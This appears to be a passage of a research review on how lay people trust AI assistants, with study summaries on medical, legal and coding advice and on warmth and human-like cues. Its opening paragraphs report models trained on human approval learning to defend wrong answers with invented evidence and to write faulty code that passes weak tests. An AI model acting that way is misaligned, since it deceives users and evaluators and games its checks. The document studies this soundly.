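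The judges' feedback suggested that this happened because the question-answering models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, while the programming models made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for and wrote faulty programs that still passed the judges' tests. Nobody had told the models to mislead. The judges were experienced readers and programming students who could have found the errors with more time, so they were better placed to catch them than most lay users.

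The models were far smaller than the assistants people use now, and the judges had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The result is best read as evidence that approval and correctness can diverge under ordinary training, not as an estimate of how far they have diverged in any current assistant.

Approval may be only part of the cause. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that fits it, much as people come to favour a choice they have made. Their materials show how easily a model can produce reasons to match the confidence it is told to express. On a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 defended its correct answer with the conservation of momentum when told to be sure, but suggested that the stuck carts might move in different directions when told to be unsure. If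 this second explanation is right, better-informed raters would not fully solve the problem, because the model would still tend to fit its reasons to an answer it had already given.

### Rewarding right answers and honest doubt

Much of this argument depends on training rewarding answers that people approve of. Developers now also use programs to check answers and reward the correct ones, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. An invented justification earns no reward if the final result is wrong. This should weaken the incentive for persuasive answers and make assistants right more often.

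How much an automatic test helps depends on how thorough it is. In the programming part of Wen and colleagues' experiment, models earned a reward when their programs passed the two simplest tests for the problem, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. The models learned to pass such tests without getting better at the task. More thorough tests would have caught more of the faults. Most questions about whether a court would enforce a tenancy clause have no comparable test, so training on them still depends largely on somebody's judgment.

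Rewarding only right answers also gives an assistant no reason to admit doubt. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing always does at least as well as "I don't know". A developer can instead have the assistant state its confidence and grade it with the Brier score, where lower is better. An assistant with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.24 if it states 60%, and about 0.36 if it states 95%. Stating the true chance always gives the best expected score, so this kind of training rewards the assistant both for being right and for reporting its confidence accurately.

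Lay users usually read words rather than percentages, so checking an assistant's calibration also requires knowing how people interpret those words. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) used a language model to phrase the same answer in 50 ways, from high confidence to declining to reply. People then annotated the phrases, and the researchers used this data to compare how several models express confidence in words. A phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" is calibrated only if answers containing it are right as often as readers take it to mean.

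In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, all three models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did, which suggests that the wording could have conveyed useful information. But these models are old, as are those in both experiments by Kim and colleagues. The results show that people respond to expressed doubt and can benefit from it, not how often a current assistant expresses doubt when it should. The woman cannot find that out by reading one answer, however candid it sounds.

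## Lay people using assistants for medicine, law and code

Misplaced trust is only one reason someone might make a bad decision with an assistant's help. The assistant might give a wrong answer to a clear question. Communication might also fail, for example if a woman asking about ibuprofen doesn't mention her kidney disease or skims past the warning in the answer. Trust becomes relevant once she has an answer, understands it and has to decide how much weight to give it. Few studies can separate these failures, and some results that look like over-reliance mostly have other causes.

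### Lay ratings of medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed people finished answers, so participants didn't have to converse with an assistant. The researchers collected 150 patient questions with doctors' answers from the website HealthTap, then generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early language model. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each, using 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 from doctors.

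In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time and felt about as sure of their wrong guesses as of their right ones. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer | Called valid | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
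| Doctor's | 81% | 3.97 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They called the high-accuracy ones valid only slightly more often. If 56% of answers are accurate, a lay reader's judgment that one is valid raises the chance that it is accurate to only about 58%. A rejection would lower the chance to about 33%, but readers rejected few answers.

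In one published example, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no, explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and describes treating it with a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer is that the surgery may help but that there is no guarantee. Anyone who does not know that this is the wrong operation would find the answer suitably cautious.

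The physicians' ratings complicate the claim that people "over trust" these answers. Three of the four physicians also rated the doctors' answers, knowing the source of each, and rated the AI's answers lower. Six other physicians who did not know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. The high-accuracy and low-accuracy labels came from the group who knew the source, so some low-accuracy answers may have been better than their label. The low-accuracy category was also broad, since it included answers that three physicians called possibly accurate and the fourth called accurate. Lay people largely failed to tell better answers from worse ones, but they were not clearly wrong to rate the AI's answers as highly as these doctors' answers, which they also found harder to understand.

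### Where the right diagnosis got lost

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) let people hold their own conversations. Each of 1,298 participants in the UK imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. They chose among five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

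The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a human user.

| Who named a relevant condition | Share of cases |
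|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | about 69% |
| Participants using the models, in their final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with assistants, which puts its rate at up to about 48%. This is a little surprising, because internet search is not much help either. Levine and Mehrotra (2021), in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, had 5,000 American adults assess written cases before and after searching online, and found that searching slightly improved their diagnoses but not their choice of care.

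About 26 percentage points were lost before the right condition came up in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Several users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Part of the gap also comes from the test itself, because the researchers asked the models directly to name conditions, while a user might ask only what to do about a headache.

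At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right 34% of the time, so the participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad.

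Some of the answers were wrong. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the user received advice to call part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. A few users got the model to correct a mistake, and one withheld some information to test the model's suggestions against it.

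### Why this is not simply over-reliance

These participants often failed to use the models' correct answers. If they had copied every condition the models mentioned, about 69% of their lists would have included a relevant one, roughly twice the actual share. By this measure, they relied on the models too little.

Yet it would be just as misleading to say that participants should have trusted the models more. About two thirds of the suggestions were wrong, so each deserved about 34% confidence. Participants could sensibly have listed every suggestion without believing any of them, since one match was enough to count as correct. In real life, a longer list would have a drawback, because a worried patient might pursue the wrong conditions.

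It is also unclear how much of the second loss had to do with trust. A participant who left out the right condition may have doubted it, forgotten it or never realised that the model had presented it as likely. Bean and colleagues describe this as a breakdown in communication, though they also found signs that users trusted the model because of its manner, such as one who wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But the transcripts don't show how users interpreted what they read.

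Wrong choices about the level of care, by contrast, were due in large part to the models' own answers. Participants chose the right level 43% of the time, with or without an assistant, and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even someone who reported every symptom and followed the advice exactly would often have chosen wrongly.

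These results also show that published tests are a limited guide for lay users. A person who expected her own conversation to match the models' 94.9% rate of naming a relevant condition would have been badly overconfident. Bean and colleagues found that the models scored above 80% on some sets of medical exam questions while people using them on the same conditions scored below 20%. Tests in which a language model played the patient were not much better at predicting real users' results. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did.

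Outside the laboratory, people may follow health advice from chatbots less readily than advice from other online sources, but they don't seem to check it more. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of these 63 had followed the advice and 19% had cross-checked it. Both figures were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Perhaps many of the chatbot users had asked out of curiosity, with no decision to make.

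### Newer models, and assistants that ask the questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Models have since become better at diagnosis on their own, but how well they do still depends on the task. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 29 standard cases to 21 models, including GPT-5, during 2025. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possibilities to consider before reaching it. A lay user with a new symptom needs that list, because nobody has yet examined her or run any tests.

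Choosing the level of care also remained difficult. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases with no human users. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of the emergency cases it recommended an evaluation within a day or two instead of a visit to the emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was less urgent when the description mentioned that family or friends had made light of the symptoms, a detail patients might easily include. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the format of such tests accounts for part of the failure they measure.

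Neither test shows what lay people would decide. Syfrah (2025), a website that copies trial registrations, lists a trial that could help answer this. The trial, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China, finished in July 2025 and had a target of 6,360 lay participants, about five times as many as Bean and colleagues' trial. Participants diagnosed a written case unaided, consulted either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answered again. Comparing the two answers can show how often people abandoned a correct diagnosis as well as how often they adopted one. The registration gives no results.

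There is better evidence about how to prevent the first problem in Bean and colleagues' study, that users did not tell the model all their symptoms. Doctors ask for the relevant facts instead of waiting for patients to volunteer them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An assistant that interviewed its users might get some of the same information.

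*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to an assistant in the Fitbit app. Google researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the assistant. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. The other four asked questions before listing possible diagnoses. Some of these used the standard questions taught to medical students, and others chose their own. For users who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The versions that used standard questions were about as accurate as those that chose their own.

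This is probably the clearest evidence that changing the assistant can help lay users without teaching them any medicine. In a blind comparison, the assistant's lists were also right more often than doctors' lists based on the same conversations, although the doctors could not examine or question the patients. But Breda and colleagues counted a list as right if any of its top five diagnoses was correct, and they scored the assistant's lists, not the users' decisions. A patient with five possible diagnoses still has to decide what to do about them, which is where Bean and colleagues' participants lost the most.

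### Legal advice from a language model or a lawyer

Lay people may prefer an assistant's legal advice to a lawyer's. For *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues wrote 18 short questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, based on the kind people post online. GPT-4o and one of three lawyers answered each question. UK residents then rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9.

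| Experiment | People | Language model's advice | Lawyer's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source not shown | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, source not shown | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When people did not know the source, they were slightly but significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. When they did know, the difference was too small to be significant. Labelling the model's advice did not make people less willing to act on it, so the difference seems to have shrunk because labelling the lawyers' advice made people more willing to act on that. In a third experiment, another 110 people could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance. So the preference probably doesn't depend on mistaking the model for a lawyer, though different people did the two tasks.

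None of these ratings shows over-reliance, because nobody rated the accuracy of the advice. People who understood a lawyer's reply may sometimes have been right to feel less confident afterwards. For example, one tenant asked about a landlord who had agreed to a dog in conversation and then pointed to a "no pets" clause. The lawyer replied that the tenant could claim the conversation had changed the lease, but that this would be hard to argue. The model said the landlord's consent might count as a change if there was evidence for it, and suggested contacting a housing charity.

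In another example, a council had told a homeowner to build a plain timber fence instead of a coloured metal one. The model advised complying and cited two statutes. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. Homeowners who followed the model's advice might put up a fence they did not want and never find out that they probably had a choice.

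The lawyers also noticed problems with the questions. A man whose father had received a ticket asked about a "Road Traffic Offenses law", and the model repeated the name and explained what it prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the man probably meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which deals with local traffic orders, and pointed out that it was unclear whether the father had been driving a car. As in medicine, lay users may need help with the question before any answer can be useful.

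The experiments provide little evidence about whether people with legal problems are better off using an assistant. For a small dispute, the realistic alternative may be no advice, and a roughly correct answer that sends someone to a housing charity could be an improvement on that. To find out, researchers would need to follow people with actual disputes, some with an assistant and some without.

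### Code that runs but is not secure

Research on misplaced confidence in AI-assisted coding began with people who could program. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) found that people with access to an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than people without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

More recent results are mixed. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either of two tasks, with or without an assistant, although participants knew that the researchers would assess security. Most were confident that their solutions were secure. On the first task, one person with an assistant and three without one admitted that their code was insecure. On the second, two with an assistant and five without one did. So people can be overconfident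 about security even without an assistant, and the numbers are so small that it is hard to tell whether the assistant made this worse.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), an assistant may have helped the less experienced developers. Developers with and without a security background wrote about equally secure code on their own, but with Google's Gemini, those without the background scored higher on average. Across all participants, with or without Gemini, the average security score was 2.20 for those without the background and 1.95 for those with it. It would be rash to conclude from this that inexperience is an advantage.

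Many people who worry about security still don't raise it with the assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), most of the 14 participants said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and they generally rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. But none mentioned security in their first request, and only two spotted a security problem that the task had not pointed out. Although their stated trust was reasonable enough, it had no effect on what they asked for or looked at.

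### Building software without being able to program

Since 2025, people with no programming training have been able to build whole applications by describing what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. The user runs the result, reports what is wrong and asks the assistant to fix it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who could not program but built an application this way, working in Romanian, to manage school trips for herself and her colleagues. The assistant made significant mistakes, but she found enough of them to get a working application without expert help. She had completed an online course on Google's AI tools, so other beginners may find it harder.

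*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, found the same speed but less checking. People without software experience quickly made usable applications, but many vibe coders skipped testing or asked the AI to check its own work. Some could not repair the applications they had built. However, people who write about their projects online are not a random sample, and they tend to post about dramatic successes or failures rather than routine work.

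In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) asked 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals the same questions. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code, including its weaknesses, but they used assistants differently. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never checked were non-programmers. Non-programmers were also more likely to let the assistant write most or all of the code and less likely to give it data, examples or other context.

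Non-programmers seem to have a roughly sensible view of the assistant's overall reliability but few ways to tell which of its outputs are wrong. Running an application, like trying out the booking form, does not test its security. Urging them to read code they cannot understand would make little sense, and people who report "never checking" may partly be describing this inability. All of this evidence is self-reported, and about a quarter of the people Fawzy and colleagues could match to an earlier survey had changed their answer about their level of programming experience.

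How much harm this does depends on what people build. About half of the non-programmers had made small scripts, where a mistake mostly affects the person who made it. Around a third had made web or mobile applications, and one in six had used vibe coding for production work, where other people's data may be at risk. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that in vibe coding, the AI may make decisions that affect security without any explicit human design or review. The user then can't judge whether to trust those decisions, because she doesn't know they were made.

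### Lay people and experts on the same task

Few studies compare lay people and experts directly. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all the models favourably and found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand. Fifteen raters is a small sample, but the results are consistent with those of Shekar and colleagues. They suggest that lay people would have difficulty choosing between assistants by how good their medical answers seem.

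Some training seems to make a large difference to how much an assistant helps people. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an assistant chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with an assistant got it right and none of the others did. Bean and colleagues found no comparable improvement among their participants.

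The students may have avoided both of the lay participants' losses by knowing which findings to report and recognising a plausible diagnosis. But the two trials used different cases, models and instructions, and even medical students have a lot to gain from help in rheumatology. A trial that gave lay people and medical students the same cases and the same assistant would show how much of the difference is due to training.

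Expertise protects people less reliably in code. Professionals told Fawzy and colleagues that they check more, but in *From Preventive to Reactive*, experienced participants were no more likely than others to mention security at the start. In the study where nobody's code was fully secure, less experienced programmers judged the security of their own code somewhat less accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant. An expert may be able to find a flaw but not look for it, much as the pilots who knew that forecasts fail did not always think about the forecast.

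### How soon and how visibly errors show

How quickly a mistake comes to light seems to depend more on the kind of mistake than on the field, although one might expect mistakes to surface fastest in code, then in medicine, and slowest in law.

| Mistake | When it shows | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| A script stops halfway | Within seconds | An error message |
| A script overwrites photographs | When she looks for one of them | A missing picture |
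| A booking form is insecure | When someone attacks it, or never | Possibly nothing |
| An emergency seems minor | Within hours or days | The illness gets worse |
| A warning against a safe medicine | Probably never | Nothing |
| A letter cites the wrong law | When the other side replies | An objection |
| Needless compliance with a council | Probably never | Nothing |

Lay users get the most feedback on code, but mainly about whether it runs. A non-programmer whose last ten applications all worked has good evidence that the next one will work, but hardly any about whether it will be secure. She may still take the working applications as a sign that the next one will be secure. In Lit and colleagues' experiment, accurate directions around a laptop's settings similarly made people readier to accept bad security advice.

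People can discover an error quickly but still too late to prevent harm. Someone with a bleed around the brain who follows advice to lie in a dark room may learn within hours that the advice was wrong. If a script overwrites a woman's photographs, they are gone unless she ran it on copies. She can't test a medicine or a letter to her landlord that way before using it.

Whether a user learns of an assistant's mistake also depends on who else sees it and whether they have a reason to correct it. A patient who brings her doctor a wrong diagnosis from an assistant will probably be corrected, because the doctor wants her to get better. A tenant who writes to her landlord with a wrong idea of the law may be corrected if she claims too much, but the landlord has no reason to tell her if she claims too little.

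## Human-like cues and what they do to trust

Suppose an assistant opens its reply about the deposit with "Amazing question!" and ends by wishing the woman luck with her landlord. Neither remark is about tenancy law, but together they might make her more likely to believe the advice in between. Many researchers worry that a human-like manner leads people to rely on assistants too much. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support this worry less than one might expect, though few of them measured what people do with wrong answers.

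### Cues and anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is a user's perception of an assistant as human-like, while human-like cues are features of the assistant itself. Examples in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) include first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I understand", emojis, names, voices and avatars. Designers can add or remove these cues, but they can't decide how human the assistant will seem to a particular person.

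Human-like cues can have little effect on how human a chatbot seems. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, randomly assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a chatbot that gave investment advice. Each version had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and friendly or machine-like language. Friendly language made the chatbot seem 0.29 points more human on a seven-point scale, and the photograph made it seem 0.20 points more human, while the name made no difference. Differences between the eight versions accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings of how human the chatbot seemed.

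An assistant can seem human simply because it converses well. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. About 68% found it at least somewhat human-like, although the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth or consciousness. A company could therefore drop the name, the avatar and the emojis and still have an assistant that many people find human-like.

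### Trust in competence and trust in goodwill

People can trust an adviser's ability, its intentions or both. Reani and colleagues call the first cognitive trust and the second affective trust. The woman's brother may badly want her to get the deposit back but know no law, while the landlord's solicitor knows the law but is not on her side. She would be right to trust her brother's goodwill and the solicitor's competence, but she should be wary of acting on either one's advice.

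Whether an assistant's answer is right depends mainly on its competence. Warmth is at best a weak sign of goodwill, since the developer chooses the assistant's manner. Like fluency, friendliness that appears in every answer should not change the woman's confidence. Warmth could still affect her calibration if liking the assistant made her think it more competent. It might also lead her to go along with an answer without considering the assistant's competence.

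### Social rules without belief

Older research suggests how someone might go along with a machine while knowing that it is not a person. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. People were polite to computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. For example, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did.

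Nass and Moon argue that people do this mindlessly, out of habit, and that anthropomorphism cannot explain the results. On this view, the woman might hesitate to dismiss a friendly answer for the same reason she would hesitate to contradict a friendly stranger. Asking her how human the assistant seemed would not reveal this, so researchers would have to look at what she did with the answer.

The computers in those experiments were much simpler than today's assistants. Assistants might therefore trigger social habits more easily, unless people have since grown used to machines that talk.

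### Sounding capable and sounding friendly

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared warmth with competence in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. They had 115 people, aged 21 on average, hold over 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. Participants rated each combination on seven-point scales.

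| Change in the chatbot | Change in trust | Change in how human it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.97 | No significant effect |
| Competence, medium to maximal | +0.34 | No significant effect |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.54 | +1.02 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.29 (not significant) |

Participants' trust in the chatbot depended mostly on its competence, while its warmth made it seem human. The other 57 participants talked to versions that differed in empathy. They trusted the chatbot about half a point more when it showed that it understood their feelings. When it appeared to share those feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it more.

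The size of the gap between competence and warmth depends on how bad the minimal versions were. A chatbot instructed to be barely competent would lose anyone's trust, and no company would release it. The step from medium to maximal is probably closer to a choice a developer would face, and the gap was much smaller there. Participants also only gave ratings, so the experiment did not test whether a competent manner would lead them to accept a wrong answer.

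Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured behaviour as well as ratings in a second experiment, with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The least human-like version of their chatbot had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style. The most human-like version had a human emoji, a local first name, informal language and varying reply speeds, and it showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. Participants rated it 0.39 points more human-like on a five-point scale than the least human-like version, but not significantly more competent or intelligent.

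Participants then played a trust game, deciding how many of 100 points to give the chatbot. They gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount, and the data ruled out all but a small average difference. This fits the results of Kadambi and colleagues. If trust mostly follows perceived competence, cues that don't change perceived competence should have little effect on trust. People did write more to the human-like version, so the cues were strong enough to affect behavior.

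The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after using a more human-like version, while Japanese participants reported less after using one with the name and informal style but without the added empathy. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They also write that human-like design reliably increased anthropomorphism in every country, but the full set of cues had a significant effect on it in only three of the six.

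The trust game is a doubtful measure of how much people trust advice. Giving points to a partner depends on expecting fair treatment, which is closer to trust in the partner's goodwill than in its competence. The conversations were also about everyday subjects with little at stake. Someone who would not give a friendly chatbot extra points might still be more likely to believe what it says about ibuprofen.

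### Perceived human-likeness and perceived risk

The investment experiment used a scenario in which following a chatbot's advice could lose people money. After the chatbot recommended an investment, participants rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow the recommendation. For each extra point of human-likeness, trust in the chatbot's competence was about 0.22 points higher and trust in its goodwill about 0.40 points higher. People who trusted its competence more also saw less risk.

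Reani and colleagues then split the relationship between human-likeness and perceived risk into an indirect part, through trust in competence, and a direct part. The table shows how much perceived risk, on a seven-point scale, changed with each extra point of human-likeness.

| Self-rated knowledge of finance | Through trust in competence | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.09 | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.05 |
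| High | −0.06 | +0.16 | +0.10 |

Among people who knew little about finance, seeing the chatbot as more human was linked to lower perceived risk only through trust in its competence. A person who found the chatbot three points more human would rate the risk only about 0.15 points lower. The estimated link through trust in its goodwill is to slightly higher perceived risk, and including it would bring the total close to zero.

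Among knowledgeable people, human-likeness was associated with higher perceived risk overall. Reani and colleagues suggest that these people may see an emotional tone as a sign of selling rather than careful analysis. In their abstract, they describe the indirect effect in this group as also positive, but in their results it is negative, though weaker than among novices.

Everything in this table is correlational. The researchers randomly assigned the cues, so the cues did make the chatbot seem slightly more human. But they did not assign how human the chatbot seemed to each participant, how much participants trusted it or what they knew about finance. Someone who likes chatbots may rate one as humanlike, competent and safe without any of these opinions causing the others.

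The cues themselves had no significant effect on either kind of trust. However, the most human-like version seemed only 0.57 points more human than the most machine-like one. Even if the link from human-likeness to trust in competence were entirely causal, this difference would add only about an eighth of a point of trust (0.57 × 0.22), which the experiment could easily have missed with about 157 people per version. The experiment also did not test whether anyone's view of the risk was accurate, so lower perceived risk was not necessarily a mistake.

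### Attributing a mind to an assistant

People can anthropomorphise an assistant by thinking it is intelligent or by thinking it has feelings, and the two beliefs may affect reliance differently. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states. On average, they rated abilities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, at 59 out of 100, and those related to experience, such as happiness and fear, at 12.

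The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's. When the advice differed from their answer, they switched 58% of the time. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it somewhat less often.

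People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (−0.10). From a questionnaire alone, we would have inferred that believing a machine is conscious leads people to rely on it.

These results are also correlational, and they concern reliance in general rather than over-reliance. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, as often as people's own first answers, so switching to it left their accuracy almost unchanged.

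Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. The companion video led people to attribute more thought and feeling to the models. But people who saw it reported less trust in the models' output than people who saw the tool video (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7).

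In a follow-up, 604 people saw one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional assistant from the earlier experiment on explanations and sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. People agreed with it 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% of the time after no video, so there was no sign that seeing assistants as companions increased reliance. But Chen and colleagues did not test the effect on wrong answers separately, and they could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

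The machine video's one effect was to make people less likely to agree with answers that contradicted themselves, as half of Theta's did. They agreed with these answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups. Thinking of an assistant as a machine may make people more alert to contradictions. This could not help much in the experiment, because right answers contradicted themselves as often as wrong ones, but it might help with an ordinary assistant that contradicts itself more often when it is wrong.

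### Warmth and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether warmth makes people accept wrong answers. Its 199 participants were given six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time, and participants could search the web or use any other source. About half of them saw the answers in a neutral style. The rest saw the same answers in a warm style, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the subject further at the end.

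Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.03). Someone who would accept half of a neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of a warm one's. The difference was about the same between a person with average trust in chatbots and one whose trust was a standard deviation higher.

Warmth had no significant effect on how often people checked other sources. Only seven participants mentioned it when explaining how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. The small number who mentioned warmth is consistent with the social-rules view, which holds that people are unaware of such an influence, but it is equally consistent with warmth having little influence on them.

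The result warrants caution. The estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large, though it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057), so there is no good evidence that warmth affects agreement with wrong answers in particular. The effect across all answers was also not significant (p = 0.077). Warmth made a significant difference in only one of the nine statistical models that Yazan and colleagues report, and people with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer questions right.

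If a warm manner makes people accept more answers, right and wrong alike, the harm it does depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose it raises the number of answers a user accepts from 70 in 100 to 82. If the assistant is right half the time, about six of the 12 extra answers would be wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, about one would be wrong, and the warm manner would leave the user better off unless accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

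### Do human-like cues cause over-reliance?

Human-like cues cause over-reliance only if they make people act on wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. Experiments show fairly well that these cues can make an assistant seem more human, but it is much less clear whether this leads to over-reliance. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, summarised by Ferrario and colleagues, found that human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on people's social responses. Those responses included rapport and mood as well as trust and behaviour, so the average effect is only weak evidence about reliance on wrong advice.

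Conversation itself may matter more than human-like cues. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites research in which conversational interfaces for explaining an AI's decisions raised trust and also increased over-reliance when the AI was wrong. But a conversation gives people more to read and more reasons to agree, as well as a more human-like partner. According to the paper, it is unknown how human-likeness leads to overtrust.

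Some human-like cues can reduce reliance, as first-person hedges did in the experiment on medical questions. Removing every human-like phrase to prevent over-reliance would therefore be a mistake.

Cues may also affect which answers people trust without changing how much they trust the assistant overall. When Dreyfuss and Raux's AI had a human-like manner, for example, more people misjudged which questions to give it. An average trust rating could miss this kind of error.

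The claim that human-like cues generally cause over-reliance is so far unproven. The best evidence for it is one significant result from 199 people. The larger experiments that found little effect on trust mostly did not measure whether people relied on wrong advice, and none of them followed people who had used the same friendly assistant every day for months.

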